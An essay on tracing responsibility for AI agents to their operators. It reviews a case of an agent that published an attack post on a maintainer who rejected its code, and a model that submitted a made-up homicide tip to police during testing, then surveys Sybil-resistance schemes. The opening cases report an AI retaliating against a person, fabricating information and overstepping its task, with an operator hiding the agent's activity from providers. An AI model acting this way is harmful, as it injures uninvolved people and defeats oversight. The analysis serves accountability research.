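# Holding people and organizations accountable for the AI agents and subagents they launch

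## Why it is hard to say who answers for an AI agent

Accountability for AI agents means connecting what an AI system does to a person or organization that will answer for it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. Some agents start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a task.

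Login systems and activity logs are mostly designed on the assumption that an identifiable human carries out each action online, which isn't true when agents act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarizes a closed workshop at which lawyers, former officials and technologists warned of a "traceability crisis". They said that agents can act without a stable identity or a clear tie to any organization, and that passing work through several agents can hide who is behind it. File-sharing networks and online communities faced an older version of this problem, in which one party could pose as many. Research on it produced two tools that might also work for agents: records of who invited whom, and methods for admitting strangers based on their links to trusted people.

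### Two cases

In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) noted that the proposal was clearly AI-generated. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed it because the project requires a human in the loop for new code. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. Days later, nobody had said the agent was theirs. Shambaugh wrote of "zero traceability" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and pointed out that one person with a hundred such agents could do the same to thousands of people.

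Six days after the attack, an operator came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, the operator described it as a "social experiment" and denied having ordered the post or read it before it went up. According to the fourth post in Shambaugh's series, the agent had its own accounts and ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, inside a virtual machine that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one careful victim's estimates. Outsiders have no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub and no way to verify the operator's story.

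In the other case, the principal was Anthropic. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia Police Department a made-up witness tip about a real unsolved homicide, recalling a person "matching the description in the area". Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not filling in a form.

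The tip landed in a spam folder and never reached detectives. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28 and, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable; 81 days had passed since the night of the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a group of cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, and rates the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That rating is fair as a description of the outcome, but in Philadelphia a spam filter and the police department's own review rules kept the harm small.

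### What it means to be accountable

A principal is accountable for an agent's act when others can trace the act to the principal, penalize the principal for it, and prevent the principal from escaping the penalty by starting again under a new name. All three conditions are necessary, because tracing alone only identifies the principal, and a principal who can discard a penalized name avoids the penalty.

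In the matplotlib case every one of them failed. Shambaugh could not trace the agent to a person, and eventually got only a voluntary, anonymous confession. He did find clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. When no system provides tracing, the victim has to investigate and then decide how much to reveal. The operator apologized but faced no consequences under a real name. The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but nothing in the set-up would stop the same person from opening another the same afternoon, so blocking an account is a very small penalty. The operator seems to have thought about the risk in these terms. *Hit Agent*, by thinkingaides, reproduces a reader's comment that quotes the operator as writing: "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account." (A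 PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.)

The Philadelphia failure was narrower. The name and contact fields on the form were blank, so the police could not trace the tip to its source. Anthropic made the connection from its own logs, because it had kept transcripts, had begun rereading old ones in July, and chose to report what it found to the police. A principal with less to lose might have deleted the transcripts. Once the link was public, the other two conditions largely held. Anthropic received a public rebuke, shut down the testing process and said it would change its training, and a company of its size cannot abandon its identity and start again under a new one. How severe the consequences should have been is a separate question, but there was an identifiable company to hold responsible.

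Neither case depends on whether a human wanted the harm. Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to the victim whether a malicious operator steers the agent or a careless one lets it drift. This seems right for tracing the operator, since the police and the maintainer needed a name either way. Intent matters much more in deciding what consequences are fair.

### One party behind many names

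Both cases involve one agent doing one thing. Responsibility is harder to assign when one principal can act through several agents or identities. Novaknown, relaying press reports, describes 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August 2026. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. There is no sign that anyone meant them to pass for 20 separate travelers. By contrast, a party that secretly runs several identities and passes them off as independent is carrying out a Sybil attack, and each identity is a Sybil identity.

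John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the basic argument in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work with nobody in charge. These networks rely on redundancy for protection. For example, a file might be stored with five members so that one bad member cannot destroy it, but this doesn't protect the file if all five are secretly the same party.

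In Douceur's analysis, a member of such a network knows other members only through the messages it receives. The member can accept an identity as distinct because a central authority vouches for it, because the member has tested it directly, or because identities the member already accepts vouch for it. Douceur shows that the last two methods can let false identities through.

About all a computer can test in a remote computer is its resources, for instance by setting a puzzle that an ordinary machine can just solve in the time allowed. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest member the network wants to admit can pass the test under ⌊ρ⌋ different names (ρ rounded down), so an attacker with 50 times the minimum gets 50 identities. This limit holds only if all the tests happen at the same moment. If a member tests one identity today and another tomorrow, the same machine can pass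 both times, so there is no limit on the number of identities.

Vouching does not solve the problem either. If a system accepts any newcomer vouched for by q accepted identities, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes. To close these gaps, all members would need nearly equal resources, and they would have to coordinate across the entire system to test every identity at the same time. Douceur calls these assumptions extreme and unrealistic, which seems right for an internet that includes both cheap phones and large data centers. He therefore concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities.

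Douceur's result applies to invite lists and networks of trust, since both are forms of vouching. But the result concerns only complete prevention, so a scheme can still limit how many false identities get in, or penalize whoever vouched for them. Agents make false identities easier to maintain, because they can write the posts and answer the messages that a person once had to. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the registered agents far outnumbered their human owners.

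### Why cheap names hurt newcomers

Douceur's attacker holds many identities at once. Whitewashing requires only one at a time: the attacker drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed its effects on a community in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

In their model, members of a large population meet at random in pairs, again and again, and each time choose whether to cooperate or to cheat. Old members leave and new ones arrive. Members sometimes make mistakes, and anybody can take a new name at any time. A simplified version of the reasoning fits in one line. Let g be what a member gains by cheating once, V_old what a member in good standing can expect from the future, V_new what a newcomer can expect, and c the price of a new name. Cheating does not pay if

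V_old − V_new + c ≥ g

When names are free, c is zero, so only the gap between V_old and V_new can deter cheating. The community therefore has to treat newcomers worse than veterans, by enough that a cheat loses out by returning under a new name.

Friedman and Resnick describe a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues", accepting poor treatment from established members until they have built a good record. They prove that no other stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. So when people can change names freely, even a friendlier community could not simply drop its distrust of newcomers, and honest newcomers are treated poorly as a result.

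In the matplotlib episode, the issue that MJ Rathbun picked up was labeled "good first issue". Shambaugh had spent more time writing it up than the fix itself would have taken, because it was meant to give beginners a way into the project. A project that cannot tell a beginner from somebody's agent relaunched for the fifth time has reason to stop offering such issues, or to demand proof before offering them.

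Friedman and Resnick consider two solutions. An entry fee raises c, so newcomers can start with some trust, but it shuts out people for whom membership is worth less than the fee. The alternative is to give each person one free, irreplaceable name per community, using encryption so that the name does not reveal who holds it. This prevents people from starting over under a new name while preserving much of their privacy. However, somebody must check that each person gets only one name, which again requires a central authority like Douceur's.

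### Who admitted, who trusts, who launched

Suppose that a firm called Riverside sponsors its employee Ana on a platform, meaning that it invites her and vouches for her. Ana launches an agent, A. To get through its task, A starts three subagents, A1, A2 and A3. Then A2 does harm, say by publishing a false accusation about a stranger. The path back looks simple on paper:

Riverside → Ana → A → A2

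The arrows have different meanings, though. The one from Riverside to Ana stands for an admission, while those from Ana to A and from A to A2 stand for launches. These links are easy to confuse with each other, and a third kind, trust, is often confused with them too.

An invite tree records who admitted whom. Every member except the founders has one sponsor, who decided once to admit them. Riverside made that decision before Ana had done anything on the platform. A record of who trusts whom has a looser structure. Ana may have trust links to dozens of colleagues who had no part in admitting her, and the links can run in circles and change from month to month. A spawn tree records which agent started which subagent. Software creates its links in an instant, perhaps for a job that lasts two minutes. Launching an agent is a stronger ground for responsibility than inviting a member, because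 whoever launches an agent also gives it its instructions, as A did for A2, and can often stop it. Riverside could only guess how Ana would behave when it admitted her.

Sybil research developed records of admission and trust because it was mainly concerned with whether several accounts belonged to one party. Subagents also need a record of who launched them, which is still missing. If A2 opens its own account, the platform sees a newcomer with no sponsor or friends. If A2 works through A's account, the platform sees A and cannot tell A2 from A1 or A3. Riverside's careful sponsorship of Ana helps in neither case unless something connects A2 to A and A to Ana. The workshop participants at the Institute for Security and Technology asked for something similar in the form of "responsibility anchors", which are identity markers and auditable records that travel with an agent between systems.

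Confusing these records can also lead a platform to penalize the wrong party. A platform that treats A as the "sponsor" of A2 might ban A. But A is a program, and Ana can whitewash its record by deleting it and launching a copy under another name. The penalty has to reach a person or a firm, and which one depends on whom A was acting for. Riverside is the principal if Ana launched A as part of her job, and Ana is the principal if she launched it for herself, though the law may divide responsibility differently.

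There are four main positions on how to connect A2 to somebody who will answer for it. Supporters of invite trees would make Riverside answer for letting Ana in, and Ana for whatever she brings in, so that every sponsor has a reason to be careful. Supporters of trust propagation would admit Ana, or A itself, only if enough trust reaches them through the network from a few seeds, identities that the platform trusts from the start. Supporters of signed delegation would require A2 to carry a chain of signed statements leading back through A and Ana to a verified Riverside, and a platform could turn away any agent without one. Supporters of liability would use the law, deposits and insurance to make Riverside or Ana pay for what A2 did.

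## Invite trees, in which members answer for those they let in

One reason to use invite trees is that a platform can find out little about a stranger who asks for an account. An application form shows only what the applicant chose to write, and language models write well. Kyle Kingsbury, who runs a small server on the social network Mastodon, suspected in 2025 that a spam campaign was using a language model to study the server, submit a plausible application and then post links to market reports. Willison (2025) quotes Kingsbury's complaint that a volunteer cannot keep screening such applicants when each wrong refusal "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".

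A member who invites a colleague knows far more about them than the form shows. The sponsor knows that the person exists, may have worked with them for years, and has some idea of how they behave when annoyed. No automated check can access this information. If the platform also penalizes the sponsor for a bad choice, the sponsor has a reason to use that knowledge carefully. The relationship continues after the newcomer joins, so a sponsor can call a friend who is causing trouble and ask them to stop.

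Invitations also make it harder for a banned member to start again, because they must find another member willing to take the risk of inviting them. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, this has the same effect as raising c, the price of a new name, but nobody is charged money. Supporters can fairly say that this matters more now that agents are cheap. An agent can write a thousand applications in an afternoon, but it would need much longer to find a thousand members willing to risk their own accounts for it.

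### From the invitation to the sanction

An invite tree needs very little software. *Invitations and invite codes* (2017) describes an invitation as a database entry that links the inviter to the invited user and holds a unique code and perhaps an expiry date. The field for the invited user is blank until somebody uses the code. After that, the entry records who let the new account in, and the tree is made up entirely of these links.

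Somebody has to decide how many invitations each member gets. *Trust by Association* (Kellett, Tran and Li, 2010) gives Gmail as an early example. Google first opened it by invitation only, and let users invite more people the longer they went without sending spam or otherwise misbehaving.

When an account causes trouble, a moderator can trace it to its sponsor, then to the sponsor's sponsor, and so on up to a founder. The path is short even on a large platform. If every member invited five others, a million people would fit within nine steps of one founder. The moderator can also check who else the same sponsor let in. A sponsor who let in one bad account may have been unlucky, but five suggest that the sponsor is careless or acting as a front.

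The mildest response is to warn the sponsor, who may not know what the newcomer has been doing. A warning suits an honest mistake and takes the platform almost no effort. A stronger step is to take away the sponsor's invitations. This removes the power they used badly, leaves the rest of their membership intact, and stops them from making more bad admissions even if they don't care about the penalty. A platform can also lower the sponsor's standing, so that they lose privileges or pay more for the service.

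Banning the sponsor is much harsher. It makes sense when the sponsor knew what the newcomer intended, or when the two accounts belong to one party. Banning sponsors for a single wrong guess would probably stop sensible people from inviting anyone. A platform can go further and ban the whole branch, meaning everyone the sponsor admitted, everyone those members admitted, and so on. The reasoning is that a front's invitees are probably fronts too, but the ban also hits any honest people in the branch.

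Kellett and colleagues would ordinarily avoid banning a whole branch of the invite tree. When their network expels a member, one of that member's better-scoring invitees takes the empty place and becomes responsible for the others. A human administrator would investigate and decide how many accounts to remove only if a sponsor had gathered a large group of bad ones.

### Putting a price on a bad invitation

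These sanctions all depend on a moderator's judgment. Kellett and colleagues wanted a penalty that would work by arithmetic, in a file-sharing network that people could join only by invitation. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2022), in *Survey on social reputation mechanisms*, place the result among the methods that tie a person's reputation to that of their acquaintances. It takes the scores from an existing reputation system and blends each member's score with those of the people they invited:

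A(x) = (1 − α) · T(x) + α · ΣT(y) / c

Here T(x) is the member's own score, between 0 and 1, from the existing system. The sum runs over the c members whom x invited, so the last term is α times their average score. The weight α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the invitees count. The network then uses A(x) as the member's score, and a higher score could bring cheaper transactions or faster downloads.

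For example, a sponsor whose own score is 0.9 might have a weight of 0.3 and two invitees who score 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5.

Before expulsion: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78

After expulsion: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90

Keeping the bad invitee lowers the sponsor's score by 0.12, and expelling them restores all of it. To stop sponsors from expelling honest members who merely lower the average, Kellett and colleagues give a third party the power to remove members, protect anyone whose score is above a set minimum, and suggest a grace period for newcomers.

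The formula uses the invitees' own scores, T(y), not their blended scores, so a sponsor answers for how the invitees behave but not for whom they invite in turn. Kellett and colleagues considered passing blame all the way up the tree but rejected it. They thought it unfair to hold members responsible for strangers far below them, and an attacker could bring in several layers of bad accounts to lower the scores of everyone above them. Because blame stops at one level, however, a well-behaved front account can shelter bad accounts by putting another front account between itself and them.

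Expelling a bad invitee can also lower the sponsor's score, because the formula sets the last term to zero for a member with no invitees. If the sponsor's only invitee is the one at 0.1, the sponsor scores 0.66 with that invitee and 0.63 without. Kellett and colleagues later add terms that reward members for inviting more people, which can make the problem worse. With their simulation settings, the sponsor with two invitees drops from 0.68 to 0.61 after expelling the bad one, because the revised formula sets a minimum of two invitees and in effect counts a missing one as zero. If the sponsor also has a third invitee at 0.9, expelling the bad one raises the score from 0.78 to 0.90. A sponsor who falls below the minimum can look for a replacement, but newcomers start with the lowest possible score, so the sponsor may do better for a while by keeping someone they know to be bad.

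The simulation compared the revised formula with EigenTrust, an established method that scores each member using all the members' reports about their dealings. EigenTrust also supplied each member's own score for the blend. The network had 60 honest members, 30 malicious ones and 10 selfish ones who took files but never offered any. Each malicious member behaved well for its first 30 rounds, then sent bad files and lied about its transactions. In each of the 1,000 rounds, half the members looked for a file. They usually chose a supplier at random, with better odds for suppliers with higher scores.

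Without expulsions, the blended score allowed roughly 10% more transactions with malicious members per round than EigenTrust alone. Some malicious members had been assigned honest invitees, whose good scores raised their own. Kellett and colleagues added a rule that expelled members when fewer than 55% of their transactions were reported as successful. Within 200 rounds, almost every transaction was with an honest member, while under EigenTrust roughly 10% were still with malicious ones. The rule removed half of the 30 malicious members and none of the 60 honest ones. With a threshold of 60%, it also removed 12 honest members.

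This is weak evidence for the invite tree itself. EigenTrust ran without any expulsion rule, so the comparison mostly shows that expelling bad members helps. The program also applied the rule automatically, whether or not a sponsor would want to expel anyone, and it assigned newcomers to sponsors at random, so what sponsors know about newcomers played no part. Kellett and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say the rule would not work in a real network, because it starts to expel honest members once liars make up half the total, and that only a full deployment could test the social side of the scheme.

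### What communities have done with their trees

Private music trackers had used a similar system for years. A tracker is a site that helps its members find and download one another's files, and OiNK, one of the best known, admitted people only by invitation. Matthew Lane, a former member, recalls in Techdirt's *How Bluesky’s Invite Tree Could Become A Tool* that members earned invitations by taking part in useful ways and lost standing if the people they invited behaved badly. Lane's sponsor asked for a promise to read and follow the rules, and checked in afterwards. Lane remembers feeling that bad behavior would let the sponsor down.

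Members of OiNK could stay anonymous. A sponsor needs to know the newcomer, but the platform does not need to know either of them, and Lane sees this as an answer to people who think good conduct online requires real names. Anonymity also limits what the tree can do outside the platform. OiNK could take away an account that somebody valued, but it could not have told the victim of a false accusation whom to sue. It had good reason not to know its users' identities, since many of them were sharing unlicensed music.

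Bluesky, a social network, also began by invitation. Lane wrote while invitations were scarce and anyone could see who had invited whom, and reports that when a new user crossed a line, the person who had invited them often wanted to help put it right. Some of those new users wanted to come back and accept the community's norms. Lane also worried that when both sides of an argument believe they are right, penalties that travel up the chain of invitations can hurt the people trolls had targeted. These are one enthusiast's impressions of a young network. Bluesky opened to everybody in February 2024, so nobody learned whether the effect would last as the invitation-only network grew.

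Lobsters, a site where programmers share and discuss links, has kept its tree for much longer. Joshua Stein founded it in July 2012, three weeks after he was banned from the larger site Hacker News. According to Mazurek's *Lobste.rs*, every newcomer needs an invitation from a member, each profile shows who invited that user, and the whole tree is public. New accounts cannot send invitations for their first 70 days, which prevents newcomers from immediately admitting many others. During that time they also cannot flag posts or submit links to websites that are new to Lobsters. Moderators' actions are also public, and a banned user's profile shows who banned them and why.

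Peter Bhat Harkins, who now runs Lobsters under the name pushcx, keeps the invitation system mainly because of spam, which the notes for his December 2025 broadcast describe as "huge spam, every week, forever" (*Streaming*). The drawback is slow growth. Lobsters passed 20,000 accounts only in April 2026, nearly 14 years after it opened, and many of those are inactive. Stein (2023) was still proud of the invite tree but wrote that the site "didn't end up growing into what I hoped".

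Sponsors cannot easily see how their invitees are doing from a public tree alone. In March 2026, a user asked for a page that would collect an invitee's latest posts (Lobsters, 2026, *Comments of people you've invited*). The user wrote that members supposedly had some responsibility to invite well-behaved people but could not easily find out whether they had. In *My Accomplishment as a Programmer Is Learning to Copy and Paste*, pushcx (2026) took up the idea as part of a plan to turn invitations into a form of mentorship. Sponsors would help newcomers learn the site's customs and would be notified when moderators deleted a newcomer's story or comment. The aim was to add "a little more weight of responsibility", chiefly by making expectations clear. Lobsters, the best-documented public invite tree, was thus still developing warnings, the mildest of the sanctions, after more than 13 years.

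Lobsters' moderators sometimes go further. In June 2026 they banned a member who had found a flaw in the site's software. By one reader's account, the member ignored the published procedure for reporting flaws, used this one to collect other users' personal data and threatened to publish it. The stated reason for the ban was "Irresponsible disclosure and threatening users privacy to advertise a startup". The moderator explaining the decision said that the member had used the account for nothing else, and that the member's inviter had used theirs only to promote an AI security scanner. The moderator then announced "some user and domain bans", which probably included the inviter's account.

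The inviter had a poor record of their own, so this was not a case of a sponsor being punished for a friend's bad behavior. The tree linked two accounts that might otherwise have looked like strangers who happened to like the same product. The moderator found the link in one lookup but could only guess at what it meant, and wrote "employer?". An invite tree records that one account admitted another, but not whether they are friends, colleagues or the same person.

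### Vouching without a penalty

Open-source projects traditionally let anyone propose a change, and AI-generated proposals have made this a burden. Jazzband, a collective that maintained Python projects, went further than most and let every member change shared code directly. It shut down in March 2026. In the closing notice, quoted in Willison (2026), Jannis Leidel wrote that only one in ten AI-generated proposals met project standards and that an organization as open as Jazzband could no longer operate safely.

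Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026 in response to the same problem. A project that uses it keeps a plain text file of the people it has vouched for or denounced. Somebody must vouch for strangers before they can do anything the project restricts, such as proposing code, and a denunciation blocks a person outright. Automated checks on GitHub can read the file and close proposals from anyone who lacks approval. Projects can also read one another's lists, so a person's approval or denunciation in one project can count in another.

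The person who vouches faces no automatic penalty if the project later denounces the newcomer. Each entry in the file lists a username, a mark if the person has been denounced, and optionally a reason, but not who vouched for them. Hashimoto left each project to decide who may vouch and what should follow from a denunciation. A project could, for example, make a rule that it will search the file's edit history for whoever added a denounced user and take away their right to add more people.

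Vouch therefore relies on the sponsor's knowledge of the newcomer but puts nothing of the sponsor's at risk. This may be enough for its purpose, since in a small project the people who vouch are often maintainers, who will have to clean up after a bad contributor anyway. If matplotlib had used such a list, MJ Rathbun could not have submitted its proposal to the project's volunteers until somebody had approved the account. Vouch would not have identified the operator, though, and it can't control what an agent publishes on its own blog.

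### Sponsoring one's own software

Riverside makes a judgment about a person when it sponsors Ana, but Ana makes no comparable judgment when she launches A. Riverside has an excuse if a trusted employee surprises it. Ana may be unable to predict what A will do, but that is a reason to supervise A and hardly excuses her.

A platform could still enter A in the tree as Ana's invitee. It would then know whom to contact when A does harm, which Shambaugh did not. But rules designed for human newcomers work badly for agents. A doesn't respond to social pressure, so the whole penalty must fall on Ana, and the formula lets her avoid it too easily. If she runs two agents with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, she can delete the bad one and return from 0.78 to 0.90 at once. That recovery is meant to reward sponsors for removing harmful people, but with agents it rewards whitewashing. Ana can also dilute a bad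 agent's effect on her score by adding good agents, which are much easier to produce than well-behaved friends are to find. With nine agents at 0.9 and one at 0.1, her score is about 0.88.

Waiting periods also suit agents poorly. Under Lobsters' rule, A would have to be a member for 70 days before it could admit A1, A2 and A3, which is unworkable for a job that takes two minutes. But if the platform waives the wait for agents, nothing in the rule stops one new account from letting in hundreds.

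It would be more sensible to keep agents out of the tree as members and treat what A does as Ana's own conduct. This choice also determines whether A's conduct can affect Riverside's score. Suppose Ana is Riverside's only invitee, both have own scores of 0.9, and the weight is again 0.3. If A counts as Ana's invitee and its score collapses, Ana's blended score falls but her own score stays at 0.9. Riverside's blended score depends only on Ana's own score, so it remains at 0.90, and Riverside has no reason to ask what she is running. If A's acts count as Ana's and bring her own score down to 0.5, Riverside's blended score drops to 0.78. That is a reasonable penalty for vouching for somebody who ran an agent carelessly. But if Ana launched A as part of her job, the penalty is too small, because Riverside is then the principal and should bear it in full.

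## Trust propagation, which admits identities by their links to trusted ones

Trust propagation starts from a few trusted identities, called seeds, and measures how easily trust can reach a stranger through the network of links between members. An invite tree uses only each member's link to a sponsor. Trust propagation also uses the many links that most members later form with colleagues, friends and customers.

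The case for trust propagation is that an attacker can create any number of identities, but each link to an honest person requires that person's consent. Suppose an attacker persuades five people on a platform to link to identities it controls, then creates 10,000 more. The new identities can link to one another, so each may appear to have hundreds of friends, but only the original five links, called attack edges, connect the group to everyone else. Yu, one of the approach's inventors, explains in the tutorial *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011) that the number of attack edges depends on how many honest people the attacker has fooled, not on how many identities it creates. Ten thousand honest people would almost never have so few links to everyone else, so the attacker's group stands out more as it grows.

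This answers part of Douceur's objection to vouching. A few accepted Sybils can still vouch for thousands of others, but this adds little trust, because any trust they pass on must first reach them across an attack edge. An invite tree has no similar test. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues point out in *SybilLimit* that an honest member may bring in many others, directly or indirectly, so a large branch does not prove that its members are Sybils.

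The approach also gives people a reason to link carefully. Someone with nine Sybils among ten contacts gets poor protection, because that person is more closely connected to the attacker's group than to the honest one. But the approach depends on attack edges being scarce, and Cao and Yang (2013) warn in *SybilFence* that Sybils may be able to get more of them just by asking real users to connect. Yu therefore wants links to reflect strong real-life trust, and considers an ordinary Facebook friendship too weak.

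### Random walks and fast mixing

Many of these methods use random walks. A walk starts at one identity, moves to one of its contacts at random, then to one of that contact's contacts, and so on. After enough steps, its position hardly depends on where it began, and the number of steps this takes is called the network's mixing time. In a fast-mixing network of n members, the mixing time grows in proportion to log n, so going from a thousand members to a million doubles it. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues tested data from two social networks and a database of computer science publications, with up to nearly a million people, and found that 10 to 20 steps were usually enough.

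Walks that start among honest people seldom come across an attack edge. If there are g attack edges and n honest members, a walk of w steps from a randomly chosen honest member has at most this chance of crossing one:

g × w / n

With a million honest members, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, the chance is at most 2%, however many Sybils there are.

Researchers disagree about whether real networks mix this fast. Yu traces much of the disagreement to how studies treat people with few links. Studies that supported the assumption usually removed these people from the data, and studies that rejected it did not. The SybilLimit tests left out everyone with fewer than five links, which in some networks would remove more than half the members. Yu defends this cutoff as a condition of entry, requiring newcomers to find five contacts before others accept them. That is reasonable for a close community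 but hard on a newcomer who knows nobody. Slower mixing weakens the protection gradually. If the mixing time doubles and the walks lengthen to match, the limit on accepted Sybils roughly doubles.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues designed *SybilGuard* (2008) to work without a central operator. Each member decides whom to accept, so every honest member acts as their own seed.

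Each member first fixes a random rule for passing messages along. Ana, for example, might pass whatever arrives from Ben to Carla, from Carla to Dev, and from Dev to Ben. A path that follows these rules is called a random route. It resembles a random walk, but two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on.

Each member then sends out routes and registers a cryptographic key with the people along them. Each route has on the order of √n log n steps, or about 2,000 in a network of one million people. To check a stranger, Ana looks for someone who is on both her route and the stranger's, and asks that person to confirm the stranger's key. Routes this long nearly always cross if both people are honest, for the same reason that two people in a modest crowd probably share a birthday.

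A Sybil's route can meet an honest member's route only by crossing an attack edge, unless the honest member's route enters the attacker's group. All routes that cross the same attack edge follow the same path from there and differ only in how many steps they have left. If routes are 2,000 steps long, at most about 2,000 distinct routes can cross each attack edge, so each edge admits at most about 2,000 Sybils.

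This limit is loose. With 500 attack edges, a network of a million honest members could admit a million Sybils. Above about 15,000 attack edges, the guarantee fails altogether because too many honest members' routes enter the attacker's group.

SybilLimit replaces the long routes with many short ones. Each member sends out on the order of √m routes, where m is the number of links between honest members. Each route is on the order of log n steps long, and the member registers a key only at the route's last link. Ana accepts a stranger if one of her routes ends at the same link as one of theirs and the person there confirms the stranger's key. Short routes are less likely to enter the attacker's part of the network, and they give an attacker far fewer places to register keys.

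Some of Ana's many routes will still end among Sybils, who can fake any match there. She therefore counts how many identities she has admitted through the last link of each route, and rejects anyone who would push a count far above the average. This limits how many Sybils can get in through any one route.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Sybils accepted per attack edge | order of √n log n | order of log n |
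| Sybils accepted per attack edge, one million honest members | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges up to which the limit holds | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for Sybils to equal honest members | about 500 | about 100,000 |

The figures for one million members come from experiments on an artificial network. The growth rates omit constant factors, so they do not yield these figures at n = 1,000,000. On several real networks, according to Yu, SybilLimit accepted about 95% of honest members and 10 to 20 Sybils per attack edge.

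Yu and colleagues prove that SybilLimit comes within a factor of log n of the best possible result for a method that relies only on the network's mixing, which leaves little room for improvement. No such method can detect every Sybil, because an attacker can always add a few behind each attack edge without noticeably slowing the mixing.

### SybilRank and a small example

In SybilGuard and SybilLimit, members compare routes because none of them can see the whole network. A company that runs a social network can see every link, so it can calculate a score for everyone at once. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues describe SybilRank, which calculates such scores, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012). They tried it at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with 11 million users.

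Staff first choose seeds by checking some accounts by hand. The program divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds, then spreads it in rounds. In each round, every identity gives away all its trust in equal shares to its contacts, and collects the shares they send:

Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u)

Here Tᵢ(v) is the trust that identity v holds after round i, the sum runs over v's contacts u, and deg(u) is the number of links u has. The total amount of trust never changes.

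In this example, four honest people, Bea, Carl, Dina and Emil, are all linked to one another. Two Sybils, X and Y, are also linked to each other. Emil has accepted a link from X, which is the only attack edge. Bea is the seed and starts with 36 units.

In round 1, Bea gives 12 units to each of her three contacts, Carl, Dina and Emil. In round 2, Carl and Dina each give 4 units to each of their three contacts, and Emil gives 3 units to each of his four contacts, including X. Carl therefore ends up with 4 units from Dina and 3 from Emil.

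| Identity | Links | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Trust per link after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bea (seed) | 3 | 36 | 0 | 11 | 3.67 |
| Carl | 3 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Dina | 3 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Emil | 4 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 2.00 |
| X | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

SybilRank ranks identities by the last column, where every honest person scores above both Sybils. It divides trust by the number of links because identities with many links collect more trust. Emil, for example, holds more trust than Carl after round 2 only because he has an extra link. Without the division, honest people with few friends would fall to the bottom of the ranking and Sybils with many fake friends would rise.

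Stopping early matters just as much, because if the rounds went on indefinitely, trust would keep crossing Emil's link to X until all six identities had 2.25 units per link, and the ranking would be useless. SybilRank stops after on the order of log n rounds. By then, trust has spread fairly evenly among honest members of a fast-mixing network, but little of it has crossed the attack edges.

Adding Sybils does not help X. With ten fake friends instead of one, X would still receive only 3 units by round 2, or 0.27 per link. Without any fake friends, X would have 3 units per link, enough to rank above Carl, Dina and Emil. A single Sybil behind an attack edge can pass for an honest member, and SybilRank limits only how many can do so. Cao and colleagues prove that if attack edges fall at random in a fast-mixing network, at most on the order of log n Sybils per attack edge rank above honest members.

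The ranking gets worse as the number of attack edges grows. One simulation attached 5,000 Sybils to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. With 1,500 attack edges, a randomly chosen honest user still outranked a randomly chosen Sybil 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

Honest people can also rank low because they belong to a community with few links to the seeds. At Tuenti, a program divided the network into communities, and staff then checked about 100 accounts to find seeds across them. The method still only ranks accounts, so employees have to inspect those at the bottom to determine which are fake. Most of the lowest-ranked accounts at Tuenti turned out to be fake.

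New accounts have few links to judge by. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a method tested on Facebook that also considers who a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. For users who had sent only a few requests, it scored above 90% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

### Trust that flows through links

Other methods treat links as pipes with limited capacity. A path can carry only as much trust as its narrowest link, so if its links can carry 10, 2 and 50 units, only 2 units reach the end. Trust can also arrive by several paths at once, and the largest total that can arrive is called the maximum flow. It equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would cut the source off from the destination. Every path from a seed to the Sybils crosses an attack edge, so the total capacity of the attack edges limits how much trust can reach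 the Sybils as a group.

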